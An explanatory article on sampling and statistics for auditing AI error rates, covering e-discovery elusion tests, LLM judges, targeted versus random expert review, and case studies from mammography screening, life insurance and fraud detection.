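Drug companies use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex, but only the cases in that subgroup count. If a hospital checks 300 drafts, 60 from each of five departments, and finds no errors, it can claim an error rate below 1% for the whole hospital but only below 5% for each department.

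### The elusion test in document disclosure

In American litigation, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. In a large case, software or a keyword search sets aside most of the collection as irrelevant, and lawyers call these rejected documents the null set. The elusion rate is the share of the null set that is actually relevant. Lawyers estimate it with an elusion test, in which they review a random sample of the null set.

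In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.* (2018), a drug-pricing case, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered the drug company to do such a test. The plaintiffs had asked for a sample with 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points, which requires about 2,400 documents. The company objected to the expense but offered no evidence of it. Verizon's lawyers spent $8.50 a document in the MCI review, and at that rate the test would cost about $20,000, a small sum in a case that probably involved millions of documents.

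*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example of how to use the result. A search has found 4,000 relevant documents and set aside 100,000 others. Reviewers read a random sample of 1,078 of the documents set aside and find three relevant ones.

**elusion rate = 3 ÷ 1,078 = 0.28%**

**documents missed = 0.28% × 100,000 = about 280**

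**share of relevant documents found = 4,000 ÷ (4,000 + 280) = 93%**

Lawyers call the last figure recall. This estimate is based on only three documents, so the range matters more than the single figure. The true elusion rate is probably between 0.06% and 0.81%, which means 60 to 810 missed documents and a recall of 83% to 99%.

If relevant documents are rarer and the search has found only 400, the same elusion test result still gives an estimate of about 280 missed documents, but recall falls to 59%, with a range of 33% to 87%. A lawyer could truthfully report in both cases that 99.7% of the rejected documents were irrelevant, but that figure alone would not show the difference in recall.

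A 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave found this pattern in a set of 45,000 real documents, about 7% of which were relevant. Keeling, the study's lead author, reported the results in *Results Are In*, a post on the blog of the company whose AI the study tested. Only 3% of the documents that a human team rejected were relevant, but the team had missed 36% of all the relevant documents. With the AI, those figures were 1% and 12%.

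The same arithmetic applies to AI decisions that nobody reviews. In the earlier example of a targeted sample, the AI was wrong in only about 1% of the unread cases, but those mistakes made up half of all its errors.

### Errors that the elusion test can't find

An elusion test can also make recall look too high because it takes the reviewers' decisions as correct. The Redgrave team used software that learned from the reviewers' decisions and stopped showing them documents that looked irrelevant. A test of those unseen documents found nothing relevant, which implied a recall of 100%. When an expert read a random sample of the whole collection, recall was 64%. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that reviewers had wrongly rejected some relevant documents. The elusion test missed these because it covered only documents that no one had read.

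ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* uses a hypothetical example of five million documents. The arithmetic is sound, though the paper's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit when courts demand more testing.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
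| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

Recall is 76% (250,000 ÷ 330,000) when calculated from only the sample of unread documents, but 37% (225,000 ÷ 605,000) when calculated from all three samples. A person had already looked at most of the missing documents.

The sample sizes in this example come from an order in an antitrust case about chicken prices. ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost* says the order required the party to mix the three samples and give them to an expert who didn't know which group each document came from. Otherwise the expert might skim the "irrelevant" pile, expecting to find nothing in it. Courts in lawsuits over Uber and over insulin prices have since required similar sampling instead of an elusion test alone.

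A hospital could copy this design by mixing AI drafts that doctors approved, drafts they corrected and drafts nobody checked. Sampling only the unchecked drafts would miss the errors that doctors approved.

### Sampling some groups more heavily

The chicken-price order used stratified sampling, which means dividing the cases into groups, taking a random sample from each, and weighting the results by the groups' real sizes:

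**overall error rate = sum of (group's share of all cases × error rate in the group's sample)**

Suppose an AI reads income documents for 10,000 loan applications. Self-employed borrowers are harder to assess than salaried ones, so the lender samples 200 files from each group.

| Borrowers | Loan files | Sampled | Errors found | Error rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
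| Salaried | 9,000 | 200 | 2 | 1% | 0.9 points |
| Self-employed | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 2.0 points |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 42 | | **2.9%** |

Dividing 42 by 400 would give 10.5%, more than three times the right answer, because half of the sample came from a group with only a tenth of the loans.

The margin for the overall rate is about 1.4 points, compared with 1.6 for a plain random sample of 400. The larger benefit is a more precise estimate for self-employed borrowers. A plain sample would include about 40 of their files, giving a margin of 12 points, while 200 files give a margin of 5.5. The lender can sample even more heavily from groups it expects to be risky, as long as it still checks some files from every group at random.

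### Related errors, software updates and rare harms

All these formulas assume that an error in one case doesn't make an error in another more likely. In practice, AI errors often come in clusters, because the same odd form or badly worded template can trip the software every time. A common adjustment is:

**effective sample size = cases ÷ (1 + (cases per cluster − 1) × correlation)**

Suppose a hospital checks ten drafts from each of 30 clinics. If the correlation between errors within a clinic is 0.1, the 300 drafts provide about as much information as 158 independent ones. If none contains an error, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.9%, compared with 1% for 300 independent drafts. If all the drafts from a clinic share the same faults, the hospital has in effect checked only 30 cases, and the limit is about 10%.

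What counts as one case can therefore change the answer. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an automated evaluator on 20 components and found no false alarms, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Splitting the same results by operating conditions gives 54 units and a limit of 5.4%. The paper bases its safety conclusion on the 20 components and uses the finer count only descriptively. A hospital should be equally cautious about counting every sentence of a note as a separate case.

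After a software update, a sample of the old version's output may be a poor guide to the new version's error rate. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, put the same automated safeguards around five language models. When the safeguards couldn't hand difficult cases to a person, the remaining rate of unsafe outputs ranged from 0% to 50% across the models. A hospital should therefore start a new sample when its supplier changes the model. If it checks 100 random drafts a month and the model changes every month, it cannot show that the current version's error rate is below about 3%.

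Detecting that an update has raised the error rate takes even more cases. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, a hospital needs to review about 1,140 cases from each version. At five minutes each, that takes 95 hours per version.

Sampling mostly can't measure rare severe harms. To show that an AI makes a fatal drug error in fewer than one draft in 10,000, doctors would have to check 30,000 drafts and find no such errors. At five minutes per draft, this would take 2,500 hours and cost about $410,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that once a harm is rare enough, finding no cases of it in the largest affordable test isn't informative evidence of safety, however varied the test cases are.

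The theorem applies to a fixed definition of harm, so reviewers can get around it by counting milder events that happen more often. In the trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 AI outputs and rated 11 unsafe and inappropriate. That is 1.1%, with a range of about 0.6% to 2.0%, so the true figure could be nearly twice the estimate. Including the 31 outputs rated somewhat unsafe gives 4.2%, with a proportionally much narrower range of about 3% to 5.6%. Both figures apply only to cases in which the AI had raised a red alert.

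Counting milder errors works as an early warning if they have the same causes as the severe ones. A wrong dose that does no harm probably has the same cause as one that kills, while a clumsy sentence probably has a different cause.

### Correcting for errors that reviewers miss

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer is always right. Suppose an AI gets 5% of its drafts wrong and reviewers check a random 1,000. If they notice 60% of the 50 wrong drafts, they will find 30 and report an error rate of 3%. Checking 100,000 drafts would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would still be about 3% instead of 5%.

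If the detection rate is known, the correction is a division: 3% ÷ 0.6 = 5%. Reviewers also mark some correct drafts as wrong, so the full formula is:

**true error rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)**

Suppose the same reviewers wrongly object to 2% of the 950 correct drafts. That adds 19 false alarms to the 30 real errors they caught, so they report an error rate of 4.9%. This is close to the true rate of 5%, but only because the false alarms nearly offset the 20 errors they missed. If a better AI gets just 1% of drafts wrong, the reviewers catch six of the ten errors and raise about 20 false alarms. They then report 2.6%, more than double the true rate.

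The rule of three needs the same adjustment. If reviewers notice 60% of errors, 300 drafts without a reported error put the upper limit on the error rate at 1.7%, and getting the limit below 1% takes 500 such drafts. If reviewers notice only a third of errors, as the doctors reviewing patient messages did, it takes 900.

An organisation can estimate its reviewers' detection rate by planting known errors, but this estimate has a margin of error too. In the earlier example, reviewers caught 14 of 40 planted errors, so their detection rate was probably between 20% and 50%. If the same reviewers report errors in 2% of real drafts, the true error rate could be from 4% to 10%, and chance in the sample of real drafts widens that range further.

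Adding a second reviewer who also notices 60% of errors, but misses different ones, would raise the reported rate from 3% to 4.2%. The overlap between the two reviewers' findings also gives an estimate of what both missed:

**total errors ≈ first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors ÷ errors both found**

Each reviewer finds 30 of the 50 wrong drafts, and 18 of these are the same. The formula correctly gives 30 × 30 ÷ 18 = 50. This estimate is reliable only if the reviewers' misses are unrelated. If both find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, the overlap might be 24, and the estimate falls to about 38. That is still closer to the truth than one reviewer's 30, and the organisation can limit the extra work by double-checking only part of the sample.

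### When experts disagree about what counts as an error

Correcting for missed errors makes sense only if experts agree on the right answer. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested for such agreement in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, as part of an audit of seven AI systems. Each system worked through real or realistic patient cases in stages, choosing tests and treatment with only the information available at the time. In a pilot, ten people with clinical backgrounds all rated the same 50 AI decisions, which an LLM judge had flagged as errors.

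The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance.

| Question about each decision | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Does it contain an error that needs correcting? | 0.28 |
| Could it cause moderate or severe harm? | 0.16 |
| Is it clinically unacceptable? | 0.04 |

These scores are very low, perhaps partly because the judge had already selected the decisions, and kappa tends to be low when most cases belong in the same category. But agreement on harm was also poor in the main audit, which used a much broader sample. On a similar scale, agreement between the raters was 0.23 for the level of harm and 0.63 for whether the final diagnosis was acceptable. A hospital will probably get a more repeatable error rate by asking whether a draft states the correct dose than by asking whether it is safe.

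An organisation can still measure an error rate when reviewers disagree, but the result depends on whose standard it uses. For the main audit, three people rated every decision independently and the researchers took the middle score. A senior physician gave the verdict if the scores were far apart or a rater disputed an important decision, which happened for 23% of decisions. Senior physicians also checked a random tenth of the other decisions and changed the verdict on only 2% of those they checked, so the rule for referring cases to them worked well.

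The audit needed 4,116 ratings, which would take 343 hours at five minutes each. The results were still imprecise because the decisions came from only 300 complete cases. At one hospital, the AI systems made at least one potentially harmful decision in 55% of the cases where they reached an acceptable diagnosis, with a range of 43% to 67%.

Even a single expert can be inconsistent. In the Redgrave study, the expert whose judgements were the answer key marked 73 of 1,000 documents as relevant. After seeing the AI's reasons for disagreeing on 151 of the others, he changed ten of them to relevant. Cameron points out that either he had missed at least 12% of the relevant documents or the AI's reasons had led him to some wrong answers, and the study had no second expert to determine which.

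### Letting an LLM judge score everything

An LLM judge can score every output for very little money, but its scores may be badly wrong. In the audit, the judge rated 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians. A two-stage design uses the judge's scores without trusting them. The judge scores every case, experts score a random sample, and the difference between them in the sample corrects the judge's overall figure:

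**estimated error rate = judge's rate on all cases + (experts' rate − judge's rate) in the sample**

Suppose a judge marks 12% of 10,000 drafts as wrong. Experts read a random 400 and find errors in 6%, while the judge marks 13% of the same 400 as wrong. The estimated error rate is 12% + (6% − 13%) = 5%. It is lower than the experts' 6% because the sample happened to contain a slightly larger share of drafts that the judge marks as wrong than the full set does.

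Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general form of this method and showed that it gives valid ranges without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. A more accurate model makes the ranges narrower. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out a version with an adjustable weight on the judge. Each score is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output:

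**estimate = weight × judge's average on cases the experts didn't read + average of (expert's score − weight × judge's score) on cases they did**

The method is unbiased at any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased. With a well-chosen weight, it is never less precise than using the experts alone, because setting the weight to zero leaves the judge out.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many expert reviews such a design needs:

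**expert reviews = (1 − R²) ÷ (1 ÷ n\* − R² ÷ N)**

Here *n\** is the number of reviews that experts would need to do without a judge, and *N* is the number of cases the judge scores. *R²* measures how well the judge's scores predict the experts', from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). In Kim's example, experts would need to do 200 reviews without the judge. With an *R²* of 0.7 and 2,000 cases scored by the judge, they need to do 65, which saves 11 hours at five minutes per review. Scoring more cases brings diminishing returns, because the number of expert reviews can't fall below *n\** × (1 − *R²*), or 60 in this example.

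If *R²* is zero, the experts still need all 200. When errors are rare, *R²* can be low even for a judge that sounds accurate. Suppose 5% of drafts are wrong, and the judge catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the correct ones. Most of its flags are then false alarms, and *R²* is only 0.2. With 10,000 drafts scored by the judge, experts would need to review about 370 drafts instead of 456 for a margin of error of 2 percentage points. If the judge flagged only 1% of correct drafts, *R²* would be 0.63 and they would need to review about 175. Reducing false alarms can save more expert time than catching a few more errors.

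A badly chosen weight can increase the number of expert reviews needed. If the hospital gave full weight to the judge with 10% false alarms, it would need more than twice as many expert reviews as with no judge. The best weight for that judge is about 0.3.

The judge in the clinical audit was weak. Its *R²* for potential harm was about 0.06, calculated from the published rates and the agreement between judge and clinicians, so it would save at most 6% of the expert reviews needed to estimate how often decisions are potentially harmful.

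Kim also considers having experts review more cases from groups where the judge is unreliable. With 500 cases in each of two groups and *R²* values of 0.8 and 0.3, the best split needs 94 reviews, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. A poor split needs 195. But the best split saved at most 13% in Kim's examples compared with sampling both groups at the same rate, and barely 2% when the judge was only moderately better in one group. Most organisations could therefore sample all groups at the same rate with little loss.

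The calculation needs a value for *R²* before the main sample starts, usually from a small pilot. If the pilot overstates how good the judge is, the organisation will plan too few expert reviews, so Kim suggests using a deliberately low figure. The experts should also score their cases without seeing the judge's verdict. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* found that AI support made auditors of mental health records modestly faster but also changed how they scored. It advises organisations to watch for drift.

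The two-stage method uses the experts' verdicts to correct the judge's, so it also reproduces the experts' mistakes. If the experts notice only 60% of errors and the true rate is 5%, the estimate will settle near 3% even if the judge scores a million drafts. The organisation would still need planted errors or double review to account for the other 2 percentage points.

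## Which cases should be sent to the expert?

A random sample is the best way to measure an AI's error rate, but experts reviewing one spend most of their time on outputs that were correct or didn't matter much. To prevent the most harm, an organisation should send its experts the cases where a check is most likely to change something important.

### When a review pays for itself

Suppose an output has a probability *p* of being wrong, and an uncorrected error does harm worth *H*. Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. A reviewer with detection rate *d* still misses a share 1 − *d* of errors, so the review cuts the expected loss to *p* × *H* × (1 − *d*). The difference is what the organisation gains, and it should exceed the cost of the reviewer's time:

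**review a case if: probability of error × harm × detection rate > cost of reviewing**

In an invented example, a draft has a 2% chance of being wrong, an error would do $1,000 of harm, and the reviewer catches 60% of errors, so review prevents an average of $12 of harm. Five minutes of a reviewer's time at $150 an hour costs $12.50, which is slightly more, so the organisation should skip the review. If an error would do $100,000 of harm, review is worthwhile even when only one draft in 4,000 is wrong.

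Reviewers also make some correct outputs worse, as the doctors listening to heart sounds did. If they spoil 1% of correct outputs at an average harm of $200, the value of the review falls from $12 to about $10. For review after release, *H* should include only the harm that a correction can still prevent.

In most organisations, more cases will pass this test than the experts have time to review. These organisations should then rank the cases by expected benefit per minute of the expert's time. The table gives invented figures for one doctor's queue.

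| AI draft | Chance of error | Harm | Detection rate | Expected benefit | Minutes | Benefit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply about a drug dose | 1% | $20,000 | 50% | $100 | 4 | $25.00 |
| Visit note | 5% | $2,000 | 60% | $60 | 4 | $15.00 |
| Summary of a long record | 10% | $5,000 | 60% | $300 | 30 | $10.00 |
| Appointment letter | 20% | $20 | 90% | $3.60 | 2 | $1.80 |

In half an hour, the doctor could check one long summary, for a benefit of $300, or seven replies about doses, for $700. Ranking by the chance of error alone would put the appointment letters first, although checking them is not worth the doctor's time. Nobody knows these figures precisely, but a hospital that sorts its drafts into three or four levels of harm will do much better than one that ranks them by the chance of error.

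The detection rate is the easiest part of the rule to forget. If a draft is wrong because the patient never mentioned a symptom, a doctor who reads the same record probably can't fix it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that review priority should depend on how likely an output is to be wrong, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, the impact of an error and the cost of checking. In the paper's benchmark test, when there was time to review 20% of outputs, ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value caught nearly the same amount of exposure to wrong answers. Ranking by review value left less exposure after the reviews because it chose errors that were easier to fix. The benchmark used assumed values for how fixable each type of error was, so the size of the gain in a real hospital or bank is uncertain.

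*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) tested a similar idea with 25 pairings of a human reader and a task. Its method predicts how the reader might respond to a case and how much that response would improve the decision. The paper compared this method with one that considers the rewards for right and wrong decisions but ignores what the reader could add. The comparison used three sets of rewards and sent the reader between 5% and 50% of cases. The paper's method did better at every percentage under one set, did as well or better at most percentages under another, and had no consistent advantage under the third, which served as a control. A more elaborate ranking of cases is therefore worth building only where the expert's opinion could plausibly change the decision.

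### Random and targeted cases

The invented AI from earlier handles 10,000 cases a day and gets 200 wrong. Suppose reviewers now have time for 1,000 cases, or 10%, and notice 60% of the errors they see. If those cases are chosen at random, they contain 20 errors, and reviewers catch 12, or 6% of the total. If software can pick a riskier 10% that contains half of all errors, reviewers catch 60, or 30% of the total.

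The targeted review catches five times as many errors in the same number of hours, but a targeted sample can't show the overall error rate. The reviewers would report 60 errors whether the other 9,000 cases contained 100 or 1,000. They also couldn't tell if the software had started giving low risk scores to a new kind of mistake.

An organisation can get most of both benefits by splitting the expert's queue between the riskiest cases and random ones. In the next table, the riskiest 9% of cases contain 48% of the errors, the riskiest 8% contain 45%, and the riskiest 5% contain 35%. The random cases come from those the software did not target. The last column corrects for the errors reviewers miss, assuming the organisation knows the 60% detection rate exactly.

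| Targeted reviews a day | Random reviews a day | Errors caught a day | Estimated error rate in untargeted cases after 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 60 | Unknown |
| 900 | 100 | 58 | 1.1%, give or take 0.6 points |
| 800 | 200 | 55 | 1.2%, give or take 0.4 points |
| 500 | 500 | 46 | 1.4%, give or take 0.3 points |
| 0 | 1,000 | 12 | 2.0%, give or take 0.3 points |

Using 10% to 20% of reviews for random cases means catching two to five fewer errors a day, but it gives a usable estimate of the error rate within a month. Using half means catching 14 fewer errors a day and makes the estimate only slightly more precise. At this volume, 10% to 20% looks like a sensible default, with a larger random share just after a launch or a software update. A small clinic with 20 reviews a day would need a much larger random share, or many months, to get a usable estimate.

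The example assumes that reviewers notice 60% of errors in both groups. They may well do better on the targeted cases, since radiologists missed fewer cancers when cancers were common. Mixing the two groups without labels should reduce the difference.

*When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) also recommends full reviews of a random share of cases. AI errors repeat across many cases, whereas people's slips tend to differ from case to case, and unexamined errors become more dangerous as the review budget shrinks. The random reviews don't have to be spread evenly. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) simulated estimating the answers to 100 questions from AI predictions and a limited number of human labels. A method that learned where the AI was weak and used more labels there needed 18% to 23% fewer labels to match the accuracy of an even spread.

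### Signals that a case may be wrong

The rule requires an estimate of how likely each output is to be wrong. Organisations can base this estimate on several signals, which fail in different ways.

| Signal | Extra cost | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's stated confidence | Almost none | Mistakes the AI rates as near-certain |
| Agreement across repeated runs | Several times the computing | Mistakes that recur in every run |
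| Missing evidence | One short extra check | Complete evidence, wrongly interpreted |
| LLM judge | Another model's work on each output | Mistakes that the judge would also make |
| Appeals by patients, clients or applicants | Staff time to handle them | Mistakes that nobody affected notices |

The stakes of a case belong in the harm term of the rule because they indicate how much harm an error could do, not whether the output is wrong. A bank that reviews every loan above $1 million is making a reasonable guess about harm, but it still needs another signal to choose which smaller loans to review.

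An LLM judge can rank cases usefully even if it overestimates the error rate, as long as it gives worse scores to worse outputs. The judge in the clinical audit rated half of all decisions potentially unsafe. A hospital that could review only 10% of decisions would need the judge to score them on a finer scale than safe or unsafe.

### A test of missing evidence

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare these signals most directly in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*. They wanted to let a hospital accept an AI's diagnosis automatically in the safer half of cases and send the rest to a doctor. The AI, Qwen3.5-4B, is a language model small enough to run on a hospital's own computer. It questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and submitted a diagnosis.

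The software then hid the diagnosis and the reasoning and asked the same model whether the collected evidence alone was sufficient to support a diagnosis. The five possible answers ranged from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient". The software read the probability the model gave to each answer, not just the answer it chose, and corrected for the model's tendency to favour some options even without evidence. It then averaged the answers, weighted by the corrected probabilities, into a score from 0 to 1. Hiding the diagnosis and the reasoning prevents a persuasive explanation from raising the score.

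On 551 cases of seven common acute conditions, the model was right 84% of the time. Qiu and colleagues ranked the cases by each signal and looked at the top half:

- With the probabilities the model gave to the words of its own diagnosis, 89.8% of accepted diagnoses were right.
- With agreement across five complete consultations, 98.9% were right.
- With the evidence score, 98.9% were also right, for about a fifth of the computing.

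The model's stated confidence was either 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of cases. With so many ties, a hospital can't use these scores to pick the best half of the cases. At a target accuracy of 98%, the share of cases it could accept ranged from 40% to 60%, depending on how it broke the ties.

Of the 88 wrong diagnoses, the evidence score left only three in the accepted half and sent 85 to the doctors, so nearly a third of the cases they reviewed would contain an error. The results are excellent, but the score did much worse with other patients.

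| Patients | Cases | Accuracy in all cases | Accuracy in the accepted half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven common acute conditions | 551 | 84.0% | 98.9% |
| Acute abdominal pain | 599 | 81.5% | 96.7% |
| Mixed cases from nine specialty groups | 274 | 48.2% | 55.5% |
| Liver cancer, 14% of the rarer type | 181 | 92.3% | 98.9% |
| Liver cancer, 37% of the rarer type | 514 | 80.4% | 88.3% |

In one abdominal case, the ultrasound showed gallstones with some fluid but no thickening of the gallbladder wall. The evidence was sufficient and scored 0.85, but the model chose the wrong diagnosis. It got the case right in four further runs, so agreement across runs would have helped. Repetition helped much less in the mixed cases. In a case of tuberculosis of the nervous system, the model obtained a positive tuberculosis test in three of five runs but named a different wrong disease each time. Using stronger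 models raised accuracy in the accepted half to 81% and 86%.

The two liver cancer groups show that a threshold that worked before can fail when the mix of patients changes. In the first group, which had roughly the natural share of the rarer cancer, the accepted half contained one error in 91 cases. In the larger group, which had many more patients with the rarer type, the accepted half contained 30 errors in 257 cases. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of the rarer cancer rose, and approached or fell below 95% once the share reached about 20%. The same drop could happen at a hospital that became a referral centre for unusual liver tumours, even if its software stayed the same.

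The first liver result also depended a lot on radiologists' reports, which often stated the answer. Without the reports' conclusions, accuracy in the accepted half fell to 94.5%, and without any imaging reports it fell to 84.6%.

Qiu and colleagues therefore propose a test before launch. The hospital takes 120 to 300 of its own cases with known diagnoses, sets a score cutoff that accepts the AI's diagnosis in about half of them, and checks whether it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of accepted diagnoses are right. If one run per case fails the test, the hospital tries five. If that fails too, doctors review everything. In 200 simulated launches for each group, the acute cases nearly always passed with a single run, and most of the abdominal launches needed five. The mixed cases never passed, even with the target lowered to 90%. The test is strict with small samples, because a single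 error among about 60 accepted cases is enough to fail. As a result, doctors had to review everything in 72% of the simulated launches for the smaller liver group.

All the cases were retrospective, and nobody measured how long doctors spent on the other half. One of the two lead authors works for Mindray, a medical equipment company. The test before launch can't detect a later change in patients, so the hospital would still need random checks of accepted cases.

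### One radiologist or two?

The best evidence that targeting works in practice comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, an AI that scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 or that the software failed to score.

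In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), only 7.2% of scans in the AI group scored 10. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in that group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. They still found more cancers in the AI group, 338 compared with 262, with almost the same rate of false alarms.

Screening with AI could find more cancers overall while single reading still missed dangerous ones. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, which were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's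 *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

The difference could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. This met the trial's goal of ruling out a rise of 20% or more. Screening with AI also detected a larger share of all cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm.

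The AI chose which scans got a second reader, but it also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists could see its risk scores, so the trial can't separate the benefit of targeting from the benefit of this help. Radiologists called back only 39% of the women whose scans the AI placed in its highest risk group, despite an instruction to call back all but obvious false alarms.

Every woman in the trial still had at least one radiologist look at her scan, so MASAI supports giving low-risk cases less expert time, but not none. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* suggests why keeping some expert review matters. In past scans, 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening got a score of 10 from the version used in MASAI, and 93.5% got that score from a newer version. With both versions, only about 45% of the cancers that appeared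 between screenings got a 10, so the upgrade was no better at flagging cancers that radiologists had missed.

### Random holdouts in life insurance

Life insurers have used random checks alongside automated decisions for more than a decade. Traditionally, an applicant gives blood and urine samples and may have a medical examination. Accelerated underwriting lets applicants skip these steps if their records suggest they are healthy. Insurers randomly select some applicants who qualify for accelerated underwriting, called random holdouts, and put them through full underwriting anyway to compare the two decisions. In a survey by the Society of Actuaries (2019), 15 companies held out an average of 5.9% of qualifying applicants, ranging from 0.5% to 11%.

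Most policyholders will live for decades, so insurers can't wait for deaths to show whether their decisions were right. Seeman and Herzog (2024), in *Accelerated Underwriting*, analysed random checks on more than 33,000 people in 30 programmes, some made before the policy took effect and some afterwards. In 81% of cases, the full check put the applicant in the same risk class as the fast route. From the rest, they estimated that the fast route's mistakes would raise the cost of future death claims by 12%, based on the earlier checks (random holdouts), or 15%, based on the later ones, which usually relied on medical records.

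An insurer can compare that loss with what it saves on tests, as RGA's *Measuring mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting* describes. This applies the allocation rule to a whole programme. If the savings are smaller than the expected extra claims, more applicants should get full underwriting.

Seeman and Herzog, who work for the reinsurer Munich Re, say targeted audits give more protection because they focus on suspicious agents or applicants, but are less useful for monitoring. They advise insurers to start by checking a high share of cases, or all of them in a pilot, then check fewer once they are comfortable with the results. This is probably good advice for hospitals and law firms too.

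Random holdouts may also lead applicants and agents to answer more truthfully, if they know a test is possible. This matters because 40% of the tobacco users in the audits had not disclosed their habit. But about 10% of the applicants chosen for a holdout withdraw. If they are the ones with something to hide, the remaining sample makes the fast route look safer than it is. Munich Re acknowledges that holdouts are "not always viewed positively" and hopes digital health records will make the checks less invasive.

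### Which fraud analyst gets the case?

In fraud detection, deciding which cases to send also involves deciding which expert should review each one. Learning-to-defer software estimates whether a person would do better than the AI on a particular case, instead of relying only on the AI's confidence. Early versions didn't account for how many cases each person could handle. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that such a system would send every case to the best analyst, who should take only the hardest ones.

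Suppose Ana is right on 95% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, while Ben is right on 90% and 50%. They have one easy case and one hard case, and each has time for only one. They average 1.7 correct decisions if Ana takes the hard case and 1.45 if she takes the easy one.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that makes this choice for a whole team. One model estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent, and another estimates the chance that each analyst would judge it correctly. A third component then assigns a batch of cases to minimise the expected cost of mistakes without exceeding anyone's workload limit for that period. The limits can change daily as analysts take leave.

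The test used artificial bank account applications, based on real ones, and nine simulated analysts. In one typical scenario, a missed fraud cost about 17 times as much as a wrongly rejected customer. The average cost per 100 cases was 4.6 units if the AI decided everything, 4.0 if cases went to the analysts and the AI at random, and 3.4 with the new system. Across all six scenarios, the new system cut costs by an average of 8.4%, but in one it did no better than random assignment.

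Most of the authors work at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software. The analysts in the tests are simulated, so they don't get tired or resent their caseload. *FiFAR* (2023), a related dataset, extends the tests to 50 analysts and 300 scenarios, but its analysts are also simulated. The method also assumes a fixed limit for each batch, whereas *Operating Imperfect AI* argues that the decision to defer should depend on the current queue.

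Alves and colleagues warn that if the best analyst gets all the hardest cases, her error rate will rise and managers may think she is worse than the other analysts. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some random cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide fresh data for the software.

Experts also need to review random cases because a bank that declines a purchase never finds out whether it was honest. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes letting software decide alone only in ranges of the risk score where recent random audits, with outcomes already known, show that this is safe. Analysts would decide all other cases. However, a bank with few analysts may struggle to do enough audits to automate any decisions.

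### Review only on appeal

Courts limit expert review in another way. A trial judge decides the case, and more senior judges look at it only if someone appeals. *How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) proposes the same arrangement for AI decisions, mainly in medicine. A person would review the AI's decision only if someone affected by it asked.

Cohen and colleagues' strongest argument for appeals is that they reserve scarce experts for cases where an expert may have something to add. For example, an algorithm that ranks patients for a kidney might reasonably consider distance from the donor, but it may badly handle the rare case of a patient in Hawaii, who is far from every donor on the mainland. That patient could appeal on those grounds. Cohen and colleagues add that appeals let people be heard, bring out facts the AI never had, and avoid the harm people do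 when they interfere with good automated decisions.

Some proposals also borrow from the courts. Reviewers might overturn the AI only for a clear error on tasks where it is usually more accurate than they are, such as spotting a mark on an X-ray, but decide questions of fairness afresh. A specialised team could hear similar appeals together and notice patterns that can't be seen in a single case.

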